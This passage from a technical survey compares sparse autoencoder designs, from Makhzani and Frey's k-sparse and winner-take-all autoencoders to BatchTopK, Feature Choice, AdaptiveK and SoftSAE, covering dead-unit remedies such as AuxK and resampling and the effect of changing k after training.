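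A convolutional network avoids this duplication because it applies the same filter at every position. The filter represents a shape, and the location of a large value in its feature map shows where the shape occurs. One filter can therefore represent a horizontal edge anywhere in the image.

Makhzani and Frey pad the image border with zeros, so each feature map has as many entries as a greyscale image has pixels. A filter with a single non-zero weight copies the image into the map, and the same filter in the decoder copies it back, so one map is enough to reconstruct the image with zero error.

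The network trained on house numbers still learned 16 copies of the image under dropout, which deleted half of the hidden units at random. Copying reduces the error that dropout causes. If the network had only one copy, and the decoder doubled it to compensate for the deletions, each pixel would come out as either zero or twice its correct value, and the expected squared error would equal the square of the pixel value.

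With 16 copies, eight survive on average, so the decoder can give each a weight of 1/8. The expected squared error falls to 1/16 of the squared pixel value. Dropout removes all 16 copies of a pixel only once in 65,536 cases. Because dropout makes extra copies useful, it does not reliably produce filters that detect shapes.

Deleting 20% of the input pixels makes copying imperfect, because a filter that reads one pixel cannot restore that pixel when it is missing. Such filters still copy the other 80% correctly, and the learned filters show that training still led to copying despite the error.

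### One position per map, and few images per map

CONV-WTA, the convolutional design, prevents copying by limiting where a feature map can be active. During training, it keeps only the largest value in each of the encoder's last feature maps and sets all other values and their gradients to zero. Makhzani and Frey call this spatial sparsity. If sixteen maps each copied the input image, they would all keep the same brightest pixel, and the network could reproduce only that pixel.

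Each map contributes at only one position, so its decoder filter can lower the error much more by covering a whole pattern around that position. One network for handwritten digits had 128 maps and 11 × 11 decoder filters, so a single active value could fill in up to 121 pixels. Each map had 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and spatial sparsity kept 128 of the 100,352 hidden values.

The encoder in this network had two layers of 5 × 5 filters, which together cover an area of 9 × 9 pixels. Makhzani and Frey preferred a stack of small filters to one layer of large filters because stacking adds non-linear steps and restricts the functions the encoder can learn. They also found that tying the encoder and decoder weights helped FC-WTA generalise but harmed CONV-WTA. They suggest that CONV-WTA is already so restricted that tying the weights restricts it too much, though they do not show the data.

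With spatial sparsity alone, every map is active once in every image, so a filter for a rare shape would have to contribute to images without that shape. CONV-WTA therefore applies a lifetime rate to the winners of the spatial competition.

Makhzani and Frey use an example with 128 maps and a batch of 100 images to explain how spatial and lifetime sparsity combine. Spatial sparsity leaves each map with one winner per image, or 12,800 winners across all maps and images. The lifetime rule then keeps a fixed percentage of each map's 100 winners, choosing the largest. At a rate of 5%, it keeps five per map and 640 in the batch, an average of 6.4 per image. At 20%, it keeps 2,560, an average of 25.6 per image. Some images may keep many more winners than average and others none, but every map keeps some and can learn from the batch.

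They compared different rates on digits in a network with 64 maps:

| Lifetime rate | Active maps per image | Learned atoms |
|---|---|---|
| No lifetime rule | 64 | Local filters that contribute to every image |
| 20% | 12.8 on average | Rarer shapes, more useful for classification |
| 5% | 3.2 on average | Too rare and diverse to divide a digit into parts |

The right rate depends on the data. On a set of face images, a network with 64 maps already produced overly specific atoms at a rate of 10%, or 6.4 active maps per image on average.

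Spatial sparsity also limits each map to representing one occurrence of its shape per image during training, a drawback the paper does not discuss. If a face has two similar eyes, the network needs a second map or an atom large enough to cover both. This partly brings back the duplication that convolution was meant to avoid.

Makhzani and Frey distinguish their selection method from that of maxout networks, an earlier design that takes the maximum across feature channels. A maxout unit passes on the maximum with the same weight whichever channel it came from. In CONV-WTA, activations compete across positions and images, and the winner keeps its position in the feature map, so the decoder can put the shape in the right part of the image.

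*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* also compares CONV-WTA with two earlier ways of learning sparse feature maps. Deconvolutional networks have no direct path from the image to the maps, so they must run an iterative search for each image. Convolutional predictive sparse decomposition trains an encoder to predict the sparse codes. CONV-WTA trains the encoder and decoder together with ordinary backpropagation and needs no search.

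### BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues, who called TopK's fixed count per token "likely suboptimal", wrote that they would ideally constrain the average L0 instead.

BatchTopK does this within each batch. For a batch of n tokens, Bussmann and colleagues keep the n × k largest activations and set all others to zero. The encoder, decoder and loss otherwise match those of a TopK SAE, including the auxiliary loss term for dead units. In one of their configurations, with 4,096 tokens per batch, 12,288 autoencoder units and a k of 32, the rule keeps 131,072 of about 50 million activations. A single token may use any number of them.

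They trained each autoencoder on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small or layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of web text. They varied the number of units from 3,072 to 24,576 for GPT-2 Small and used 16,384 for Gemma. They tested k = 16, 32 and 64 on both models. They measured the reconstruction error and the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, often called the downstream loss.

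BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and a smaller increase in downstream loss than TopK on both language models. On GPT-2 Small, the advantage held for most dictionary sizes when k was 32, and for all three values of k when the dictionary had 12,288 units.

BatchTopK's advantage over JumpReLU was less consistent. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each unit its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. As in BatchTopK, the number of active units can vary between tokens, but the designer controls the average only indirectly, through a penalty on L0. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and better downstream loss at every sparsity level. On Gemma, it always had lower reconstruction error, but its downstream loss was better only at k = 16. At k = 32 and 64, JumpReLU's less accurate reconstructions had less effect on the model's predictions.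 This can happen because squared error treats all parts of an activation alike, although some matter more to the language model than others.

The sparsity levels in this comparison match only approximately, because Bussmann and colleagues could set the average number of active units directly for BatchTopK but had to choose JumpReLU penalties that produced roughly the desired number. They present setting the average directly as a practical advantage, since it avoids training several models to find a suitable penalty.

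The number of active units per token in a BatchTopK model ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts were for the marker that begins each text. This marker produces the same activation every time, so one unit can be enough to represent it, but TopK would still activate k units.

But saving units on this marker cannot explain much of the improvement. In a text of 128 tokens, the maximum length, using one unit instead of 32 for the marker frees only about a quarter of a unit for each of the other 127 tokens. Most of any benefit must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

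A later comparison found that BatchTopK had almost no benefit in reconstruction. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and with the same number of units as in the earlier comparison, but on a different collection of web text. At k = 40, both explained 85.7% of the activation variance. BatchTopK was slightly more efficient, using 38.3 units on average. The size of its advantage therefore seems to depend on the training set-up. Neither comparison shows that BatchTopK's units are easier to understand. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability and expected it to be similar to TopK's because the designs are so alike.

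BatchTopK comes directly from TopK, and its paper cites both OpenAI and the k-sparse paper for the TopK rule. It does not cite the winner-take-all paper, in which Makhzani and Frey had already made activations compete across a batch. FC-WTA runs a separate competition for each unit, while BatchTopK runs a single competition across all units and examples in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues may have known of the older design, but their paper gives no sign that BatchTopK descends from it.

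### Feature Choice, the lifetime rule for language models

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) comes closer to FC-WTA. It treats selection as allocating a fixed number of matches between tokens and units, where a token matches a unit if the unit is active on it. TopK gives every token the same number of matches. Mutual Choice limits only the total, as BatchTopK does, and Feature Choice limits the number of tokens that each unit can match.

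Ayonrinde describes BatchTopK as concurrent work and cites a July 2024 forum post where Bussmann and colleagues presented it before their paper came out in December.

In the simplest version, Uniform Feature Choice, every unit is active on the same number of tokens per batch. It applies FC-WTA's selection rule to language-model activations. Ayonrinde trained on batches of 1,536 tokens from GPT-2 Small with 0.8% of all possible token-unit matches active. A uniform quota would limit each unit to about 12 tokens per batch.

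Equal quotas work poorly for language because some features are much more common than others. A feature present on 30% of tokens would occur about 460 times in such a batch, but the quota would keep only the 12 strongest activations. A feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would be absent from most batches, but its unit would still be active on up to 12 tokens that lack the feature.

To find more realistic quotas, Ayonrinde measured how often each unit was active in autoencoders that OpenAI had released. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, the pattern in which the frequency of a word falls in proportion to its rank. For the unit with rank i, the quota is

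mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

with α close to 1 and β around 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. In an autoencoder with 6,144 units and the batch size above, the most frequent unit could be active on more than 1,400 of the 1,536 tokens. The quota would be about 105 for the 100th unit, 11 for the 1,000th and 1 for the last.

Feature Choice performed more than 10% worse with uniform quotas than with Zipf quotas, as measured by loss recovered, which is how much of the language model's prediction quality remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. This is the most direct evidence that the FC-WTA rule does not carry over well to language models in its original form. The rule may still have suited small images, where Makhzani and Frey needed features only for a classifier.

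One argument for equal frequencies is that, if all features carry about the same amount of information, a unit reveals most about a token when no unit is much more common than the others. Ayonrinde mentions this argument but rejects its conclusion because the measured frequencies are so unequal.

Feature Choice sets each unit's quota by its rank, so the units must be ranked first. Ayonrinde therefore trains an autoencoder with Mutual Choice and then fine-tunes it with Feature Choice. Both stages gave better loss recovered than TopK at the same sparsity, and Feature Choice also activates every unit in every batch. The main experiments used one layer of GPT-2 Small and about 10,000 training steps, or 15 million tokens, compared with the billion tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used. Ayonrinde did not tune the settings extensively, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

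Ayonrinde takes the terms from research on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Either each token goes to the k experts that match it best, or each expert receives the m tokens that match it best. Feature Choice is the second arrangement, with units in place of experts. Ayonrinde cites the k-sparse autoencoder for TopK but does not mention the winner-take-all autoencoder, so he seems to have found the same rule as FC-WTA independently.

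All of these designs assume that a larger activation matters more to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this the monotonic importance heuristic and justifies it informally. If every atom has length one, a unit's activation is the length of what it adds to the output, so a unit with a small activation can change the error only slightly. The assumption may fail if a small activation carries information that the language model needs. TopK and BatchTopK also compare units whose activations naturally differ in size, which is questionable. Feature Choice avoids this by comparing each unit's activation only with the same unit's activations on other tokens.

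### Setting k separately for each input

BatchTopK lets the number of active units vary, but the model does not estimate how many units a token needs. Stępień and colleagues consider the variation largely incidental. Several large activations may be redundant or noisy rather than representing distinct concepts. The example with input lengths shows a related weakness, since an input can get more active units simply by having larger activations.

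Some evidence suggests that the number of concepts varies systematically. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. It rose steadily with the token's position in the text in two language models, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data without a trend over time. They use intrinsic dimension to approximate the number of concepts, which would mean that later tokens need more units than earlier ones.

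They also prove that if the count is too small for the local dimension of the data, an accurate autoencoder must use different sets of units for some activations that are very close together, which makes their similarity harder to see. Their own remedy separates the part of an activation that earlier tokens predict from the part that is new.

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) choose k from an estimate of the text's complexity. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to score 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on criteria such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density. They then fitted a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to predict each passage's score from the activation at its last token. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.72.

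An S-shaped function turns the predicted score c into a value of k between 20 and 320. The examples in the paper fit

k = 20 + 300/(1 + e^(−0.6(c − 5)))

A passage with a predicted score of 3.18 gets 95 units, and one with 9.19 gets 298. Training has three phases: fitting the probe, training the autoencoder with the probe fixed, and adjusting both together.

Yao and colleagues report that their design has lower reconstruction error than TopK, BatchTopK and five other designs at equal sparsity on the language models they compared. They also show that more complex passages get more units. This follows from the formula, so it is not independent evidence that such passages need more units, and the lower reconstruction error is better evidence.

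The method needs a commercial language model to label the passages. The main experiments used only the final token of each passage, which left 250,000 activations for training. That is one four-thousandth of the number that Bussmann and colleagues used, so the ranking of the designs might change with normal amounts of data. The training loss also includes a small L1 penalty, which brings back some of the downward pressure on activations that TopK was supposed to remove. A designer no longer picks a single k but still has to choose its range and the shape of the curve.

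SoftSAE, the design that Stępień and colleagues propose, learns the count without labels. A small neural network with one hidden layer, the MLP, reads the activation x and predicts

k̂ = k_max × σ(MLP(x))

where σ is a function with values between 0 and 1. In their experiments, k_max is twice the desired average. A penalty applies when the average prediction in training exceeds the target k. Below the target it is close to zero, and above it the penalty grows almost in step with the excess. Within this budget, the network can give an input more units wherever they lower the reconstruction error.

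Ordinary TopK selection gives this network no usable gradient, because a small change in k̂ usually leaves the selected units unchanged. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore uses a soft version that multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to k̂, so a slightly larger k̂ slightly raises them. For k̂ = 1.6, they might be 0.95, 0.6 and 0.05. However, the soft version lets the model pass information through many units with tiny weights. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues freeze the predictor near the end of training and switch to ordinary TopK with k̂ rounded to a whole number.

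Stępień and colleagues also trained SoftSAE on CLIP, a model that represents images and text. The predictions looked reasonable, with few units for pictures of one object on a plain background and many for crowded scenes and pictures containing text. But the predictor also responded to features that have little to do with meaning. When the researchers covered parts of an image with black rectangles, k̂ fell, but it fell further when they blurred those parts or filled them in to match the background, apparently because the rectangles' sharp artificial edges had kept k̂ higher.

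The reconstructions did not improve. The table gives the results on Gemma 2 2B, with the average number of active units in brackets.

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8% (20) | 83.1% (19.5) | 82.1% (18.0) |
| 40 | 85.7% (40) | 85.7% (38.3) | 84.6% (36.7) |
| 80 | 88.2% (80) | 88.2% (75.6) | 87.4% (74.4) |
| 160 | 90.4% (160) | 90.4% (150.6) | 89.1% (152.7) |
| 320 | 92.7% (320) | 92.8% (302.3) | 92.0% (302.4) |

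SoftSAE explained less of the variance than BatchTopK at every target. At k = 160 and 320 it used slightly more active units, so greater sparsity cannot account for the difference there. On CLIP, the table from Stępień and colleagues does not support their statement that SoftSAE slightly outperformed BatchTopK. At a target of 60, BatchTopK explained 86.7% of the variance with 61.9 units, and SoftSAE explained 86.5% with 62.6. They argue that the benefit is in the quality of the features, where SoftSAE did better than TopK and BatchTopK on several tests, mostly at high values of k.

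Training SoftSAE on Gemma took about six hours, compared with two and a half for the other designs on the same hardware. The predictor's first layer is as large as the encoder, so it increases the autoencoder's weights by about half. Stępień and colleagues identify the soft selection as the main computational overhead and report that it becomes a bottleneck for large dictionaries, such as one with 65,536 units. OpenAI's largest TopK autoencoder had about 250 times as many units.

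## Units that stop being active and how each design prevents it

TopK and BatchTopK do not guarantee that every unit will be active. A unit that never ranks high enough gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stops learning and may stay inactive, or "dead", for the rest of training. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with two million units on GPT-2 Small at k = 32, up to 90% of the units were dead without countermeasures. They count a unit as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. The average unit would be active about 150 times in that span.

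### How winners keep winning

In the earlier example of two tied-weight units with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) at k = 1, unit 1 wins the input (2, 1). If training repeats this input until the error disappears, unit 1's atom becomes (0.89, 0.45). Its pre-activation rises from 2 to 2.24, while unit 2's stays at 1.

Unit 1 also responds more strongly to other inputs now. At the start, unit 2 would have won the input (1, 1.05) by 1.05 to 1. Unit 1 now reaches 1.36 for that input and wins it, although unit 2 has not changed.

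Makhzani and Frey saw this feedback on digits at k = 15. After the early clustering, the units that had won groups of images kept winning them in later passes, while the other units were not adjusted.

A dead unit can still recover by chance, because the winners' atoms keep changing and may move away from some inputs. Until then, the encoder wastes computation on the unit's pre-activation for every input.

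Units can also die without hard selection. An L1 penalty pushes activations down, and a ReLU unit whose pre-activation is negative on every input gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder, trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, in which only 12 million of 34 million units were alive.

### Leaky learning and the conscience mechanism

Competitive learning has the same problem in a stronger form, since only one unit per cluster learns from each input. Rumelhart and Zipser proposed leaky learning, in which the losers follow the same update rule as the winner but with a much smaller learning rate (g_l, compared with the winner's g_w). A unit that starts far from all the inputs drifts towards their average until it is close enough to win some of them.

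The drift also affects units that already work well. If g_l is a tenth of g_w and two units each win half of the inputs, about 91% of the pull on a unit's weights comes from the inputs it wins. With 100 units that each win 1% of the inputs, that share falls to about 9%, and every unit ends up near the average of all inputs. The losing rate therefore has to shrink as the number of units grows.

DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, changed the selection instead of the learning rule. His network keeps a running estimate pⱼ of how often each unit wins. Among N units, the winner is the one with the smallest value of

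‖x − wⱼ‖² − C(1/N − pⱼ)

The second term favours units that have won less than their equal share, 1/N, and the constant C sets its strength. With ten units and C = 10, the term subtracts 1 from the squared distance of a unit that has never won and adds 4 to that of a unit that wins half of the time.

The winner is no longer always the nearest unit, so the fit to individual inputs gets worse. The mechanism also pushes the units towards equal use even when the data are unevenly distributed. If half of all inputs belong to one tight cluster, several units have to share it.

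### Lowering k during training

Makhzani and Frey varied k during training and kept the k-sparse autoencoder's selection and learning rules the same. To reach k = 15 on digits, they started at k = 100, lowered it linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and held it there for the second half. With 5,000 passes through the data, k fell by one about every 29 passes during the first half.

In a network with 1,000 units, the average unit is active on 10% of the images at k = 100, compared with 1.5% at k = 15. More units can therefore develop a useful atom before the competition becomes strict. The schedule adds two settings, the starting value of k and the length of the decline. It can also require more computation early in training than a fixed small k, although this matters little for a network of that size.

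Makhzani and Frey state that the schedule lets them train all the units even at low k, but they do not report how many units die with and without it. The schedule only affects the first half of training, so nothing in the design prevents a unit from becoming inactive later.

### One guaranteed update per batch

The lifetime rule in Makhzani and Frey's second paper keeps each unit's largest activations across a batch, so every batch updates every unit's filter. Makhzani and Frey call this crucial for avoiding dead filters. The rule stays the same throughout training, so it needs no schedule for the sparsity level.

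The guarantee fails only when a ReLU unit's pre-activations are negative on the whole batch, because the activations kept for that unit are then all zero and it gets no gradient.

With a large dictionary, the rule also requires many active units per input on average, unless the batch is large too. If each of m units is active at least once in a batch of n inputs, the average number of active units per input is at least m/n.

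| Units | Inputs per batch | Minimum average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 1 |
| 16 million | 131,072 | 122 |
| 16 million | 4,096 | 3,906 |

Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments and note that earlier researchers tended to use 2,048 or 4,096. Even with the larger batch, a 16-million-unit autoencoder would need an average of about 122 active units per token for every unit to be active once per batch. Reducing that average to 32 would require a batch of 500,000 tokens.

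At this minimum, each unit is active on exactly one token per batch. Larger quotas for common features, as in Feature Choice, would raise the average above 122.

Updating a unit does not necessarily make it useful. When a rare feature is absent from a batch, the forced update pulls its unit's atom towards a token that lacks the feature. Makhzani and Frey also found overly rare atoms at extreme lifetime rates, despite regular updates.

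### Boosting units that rarely win

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, added a correction similar to DeSieno's to networks that keep the k largest activations in each layer. These networks classify images and spoken words rather than reconstructing their inputs. Ahmad and Scheinkman relate the selection rule to Makhzani and Frey's work and to older k-winners-take-all networks, and take the correction from their company's earlier models of the neocortex.

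For each unit i, the method tracks a duty cycle dᵢ, a running average of how often the unit is among the k winners:

dᵢ(t) = (1 − α)dᵢ(t − 1) + α·[1 if unit i wins, otherwise 0]

The target is the equal share a = k/m, where m is the number of units in the layer. Before selection, the method multiplies each pre-activation by a boost coefficient:

bᵢ = e^(β(a − dᵢ))

The boost affects only which units win. The winners pass on their original values, so the method does not distort the output directly.

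Ahmad and Scheinkman set β to 1.0 or 1.5. At β = 1.5 and a target of 5%, boosting adds 8% to the pre-activation of a unit that never wins and takes 76% off that of a unit that always wins. Boosting therefore works mainly by holding back the most frequent winners. Multiplying by a coefficient above 1 also has the wrong effect on negative pre-activations, making them more negative. DeSieno's correction avoids this by adding a term instead of multiplying.

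For image networks, Ahmad and Scheinkman used batches of about four images during the first pass through the data. Small batches give more frequent updates, so the duty cycles settle sooner. The drawbacks are a slower first pass and the need to choose α and β.

The same settings would barely help dead units in a language-model autoencoder. With 131,072 units and k = 32, the target is only 0.024%, so a dead unit would gain about 0.04%. A unit active on 30% of tokens would lose 36%, even if its feature is that common. A much larger β would help dead units more but also suppress common features more. Ahmad and Scheinkman want all units to be equally active because this makes a random match between two sparse codes less likely. Interpretability researchers don't have this reason to want equal activity, and Ayonrinde's measurements suggest that the features of language models are far from equally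 common.

### Resetting dead units

Resampling gives dead units new weights without changing how units compete. It identifies units that have hardly been active and, for each one, finds an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. It then points the unit's encoder and decoder weights towards the part of that input missing from the reconstruction.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a version for TopK autoencoders in detail. Training lasts 5,000 steps with 256 activations each, and the check runs every 1,000 steps:

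1. Find all units that were active on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 inputs.
2. Take the input in the current batch with the largest residual x − x̂.
3. Set the dead unit's atom to the direction of this residual.
4. Copy the atom into the unit's encoder weights and set its encoder bias to zero.

If more than 80% of the units are dead, the program skips the reset. In Mendoza-Smith's design, each unit can use only a small, fixed set of input entries, and this set differs between units. Several dead units can therefore start from the same residual without becoming identical.

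A reset takes effect at once, whereas boosting adjusts the competition gradually. However, the new atom comes from a single badly reconstructed input, which may be unusual, and the unit still has to be selected for later inputs. The designer also has to choose how often to check for dead units and how little activity counts as dead.

Resampling did not compensate for a poor dictionary structure. On the small language model Pythia-70M, with 4,096 units and 200 usable entries per atom, 0.7% of units were dead when the atoms used varied sets of entries, and 6.2% were dead when Mendoza-Smith divided the entries into separate blocks and confined each atom to one block.

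### Transpose initialization and AuxK

Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss called AuxK during training. They attribute most of their reduction in dead units to this combination.

Copying the directions at initialization takes almost no computation, and a small example suggests why it helps. For the input (2, 1), a unit with encoder weights (1, 0) has an activation of 2. If its atom is also (1, 0), the unit reduces the squared error from 5 to 1. If its atom is (0, −1), the unit raises the error to 13, and training will push its activation down. With independent random directions, many units initially raise the error on inputs where they are active.

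AuxK trains dead units on the part of the input that the winners fail to reconstruct. For each token:

1. Compute the main reconstruction x̂ from the k winners and the remaining error e = x − x̂.
2. Among the units currently marked as dead, pick those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
3. Use these units and their atoms to compute ê, a reconstruction of the error.
4. Add the auxiliary loss to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32:

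loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Leaky learning pulls losing units towards the whole input, which the winner already represents, while AuxK trains dead units to reconstruct the error that remains. In the two-unit example, unit 1 reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1). If unit 2 is dead, AuxK lets it reconstruct this error. Unit 2 still can't win this input at k = 1, because its pre-activation is 1 and unit 1's is 2. A dead unit becomes useful only when its pre-activation is high enough to win the ordinary TopK selection on some input.

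AuxK reaches many dead units at once. With two million units, a batch of 131,072 tokens and k = 32, ordinary selection has about two places per unit. If 90% of the units are dead, the auxiliary selection has about 36 places per dead unit. The dead units still compete for these places, so some may get none.

The method increases computation by only about 10% because it reuses pre-activations that the program has already computed. At large scale, the auxiliary loss very occasionally produced an invalid number, and Gao and colleagues then set it to zero so that training could continue.

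In the two-million-unit test, the number of dead units rose sharply at first and then generally fell with either measure or both. In the 16-million-unit autoencoder for GPT-4, 7% of the units, or about 1.1 million, were dead. The 90% and the 7% come from different dictionaries and language models, so the difference between them does not show how much the two measures reduce dead units in any one autoencoder. Gao and colleagues also noticed informally that lower learning rates reduced the number of dead units.

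The ReLU autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison generally had as few dead units as the TopK models or fewer, so having few dead units is not an advantage of TopK itself. The ReLU models also had countermeasures against dead units. Gao and colleagues resampled dead units four times during training for GPT-2 Small, and introduced the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training for GPT-4. The comparison shows that both designs can keep most units alive with suitable training, but not which would lose fewer units without countermeasures.

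Larger dictionaries may make it harder again to keep units active. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-4 activations grows roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of units. Doubling the dictionary requires about 1.57 times as many tokens, so if k stays the same, the average unit is active on about 22% fewer tokens during training. They note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each unit would eventually receive almost no gradient.

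### Later training recipes

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a schedule much like the one from 2013 to train 256 autoencoders on the layers and sublayers of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. K starts at 4,096, the number of entries in the input vector, and falls to its final value over the first 10% of training. With a fixed K, some units did not become active until halfway through training.

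If they used the 1,000-unit digit network, Makhzani and Frey started with 10% of their units active. He et al. started with 12.5% in their smaller dictionaries and about 3% in their larger ones, but finished reducing the share much sooner. When explaining their schedule, they compare it to gradually introducing an L1 penalty, not to Makhzani and Frey's 2013 method, so the similarity alone doesn't show that they took the idea from that work.

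Reconstruction is trivial when K is as large as the number of input entries, so the first steps do little to make the atoms useful. They are meant to activate more units before K decreases. He et al. use no auxiliary loss because dead units were rarely a problem. This can't be credited to the schedule alone, since they also initialized most of their encoders as the transpose of the decoder.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used AuxK to train TopK autoencoders on GraphCast, a weather forecasting model. They had more difficulty controlling dead units in preliminary experiments with an L1 penalty. This differs from OpenAI's experience with ReLU models, but MacMillan and Ouellette give no figures for the comparison.

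| | Number of units | When a unit counts as dead | Countermeasures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 16 million | No activity for 10 million tokens | Transpose initialization and AuxK | 7% dead in the largest model |
| He and colleagues | About 33,000 or 131,000 | Not specified | Transpose initialization for most models and a falling K | Dead units rarely a problem |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | 2,048 to 16,384 | No activity for 5 million input vectors | AuxK | Some models with low k kept dead units |
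| Mendoza-Smith | 4,096 in the main test | No activity on 5,000 test tokens | Resampling | 0.6% dead in the standard TopK model |

The criteria for counting a unit as dead differ too much to rank the methods. A unit for a rare feature could easily be inactive on 5,000 tokens and still count as alive under OpenAI's criterion. The two recipes from 2025 and 2026 show that researchers still use both AuxK and resampling with TopK.

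In MacMillan and Ouellette's experiments, AuxK took much longer to revive dead units in models with a lower k, especially those with large dictionaries, and some of these models never revived all of them. In the sparser models, a larger dictionary did not measurably reduce the error, possibly because the models could not revive their dead units. MacMillan and Ouellette passed through their data only once and suggest that other AuxK settings might help.

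## Changing the selection rule after training

The rule that selects active units during training can be changed afterwards. Makhzani and Frey relaxed it in their first paper and switched it off in their second, both times to improve classification. Users of TopK autoencoders may want more or fewer active units than the model had in training. BatchTopK has to change its rule, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

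### Softer codes for classifiers

After training a k-sparse autoencoder, Makhzani and Frey kept the αk largest hidden values for each image instead of the k largest. They chose α, which is at least 1, by testing on images held back from training. Their best network for handwritten digits had k = 25 and α = 3, so it trained with 25 active units per image and passed 75 to the classifier. For the toy images, k = 150 and α = 2 gave the classifier 300 of 4,000 units. They also kept αk units when they later trained the network with labels, and did this in both layers of networks with two hidden layers.

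They compare this to k-means, in which two nearby points on either side of a cluster boundary get unrelated codes. A soft assignment records how close a point is to several centres, and earlier research had found that this improves classification. In the k-sparse autoencoder, the 26th-largest value can likewise give a classifier information about the image, although the decoder never used it in training.

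Makhzani and Frey describe the gain as "slightly better performance" and list no error rates for α = 1, so it is unclear how much the larger code contributed to their published results.

In the winner-take-all paper, Makhzani and Frey turned the selection off completely after training. The final code of an FC-WTA network is the plain ReLU output of its encoder, so every unit with a positive value is active. For CONV-WTA they also applied max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map, for example 4 × 4 positions. If the regions don't overlap, a 28 × 28 map shrinks to 49 values, all of which can be non-zero, compared with at most one per map during training. Makhzani and Frey observed that a softer constraint gave better classification, and noted that this agrees with earlier work on a variant of k-means and on deconvolutional networks.

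The lifetime rule would also be hard to apply to a single new image, because it ranks a unit's activations across a batch. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* describes the batch selection as a way of estimating a threshold for each unit, so these thresholds could have been stored for later use, but the paper uses the unrestricted outputs instead. These outputs also served as training data for the next autoencoder when several were stacked.

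Gao and colleagues also bypass the selection in one of their tests. To check whether a TopK autoencoder has a unit for a known feature, such as a text's sentiment, they fit a small classifier to each unit's pre-activation. A unit can do well even on inputs where TopK would set it to zero.

### Reconstructing with a different k

A classifier doesn't use the decoder, so extra active units cannot worsen a reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested how changing the number of active units affects reconstruction by training TopK autoencoders with one value of k and then reconstructing language-model activations with another value, k′.

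Researchers wanted to know whether the autoencoder learns a progressive code, in which a partial transmission gives a reasonable approximation and each further part improves it. For example, some image formats show a rough picture before the whole file has arrived. In an autoencoder, the largest activation would come first, then the second largest, and so on.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK training gives a progressive code only up to about the training value of k. The error keeps falling when k′ is slightly above k, then rises substantially as k′ grows further. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k. The effect on the language model's predictions was milder. Among autoencoders with the same sparsity, reconstruction error and prediction loss are normally closely related, but changing k after training can break that relationship.

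A small example shows how the error can fall and then rise. Take three atoms of length one, tied weights and no biases:

w₁ = (1, 0, 0)

w₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

w₃ = (0, 0, 1)

The input (3, 0, 2) gives pre-activations of 3, 1.8 and 2. With only unit 1 active, the reconstruction is (3, 0, 0) and the squared error is 4. Activating unit 3 as well reduces the error to zero. Adding unit 2 then raises the error to 3.24, because unit 2 responds to a part of the input that unit 1 already covers.

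In general, let r be the part of the input that is still missing, and add a unit with value z and an atom w of length one. The new error is

‖r − zw‖² = ‖r‖² − 2z(w·r) + z²

When z is positive, the error falls only if z is less than twice w·r. Training at a fixed k does little to ensure this for lower-ranked units, because a unit gets no gradient from the main loss on inputs where it falls outside the top k.

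Gao and colleagues write that Makhzani and Frey had already described the improvement for values slightly above k. The 2013 paper reports the related but different result that a classifier performs better with αk units. It gives no reconstruction errors for a network whose k changes after training. In the example above, a classifier might benefit from the value of unit 2 even though the decoder does not.

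An autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty gives a progressive code until it uses all its positive activations. Gao and colleagues also found that training such a model with a weak penalty and then applying TopK, which keeps only the largest activations, was sometimes more efficient than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty.

### Training for several values of k

To make TopK models work at other values of k, Gao and colleagues add up reconstruction losses for more than one value, a method they call Multi-TopK. They found that two terms are enough:

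loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

L(k) is the squared error when only the k largest activations are kept. For k = 32, the training loss is L(32) + L(128)/8. The second term gives units ranked 33rd to 128th a gradient, so training can lower their values where they would add too much to the reconstruction. This produced a progressive code at every k′ tested, but the error at the original k was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK training.

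Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, take this further with a loss that averages the error over many values:

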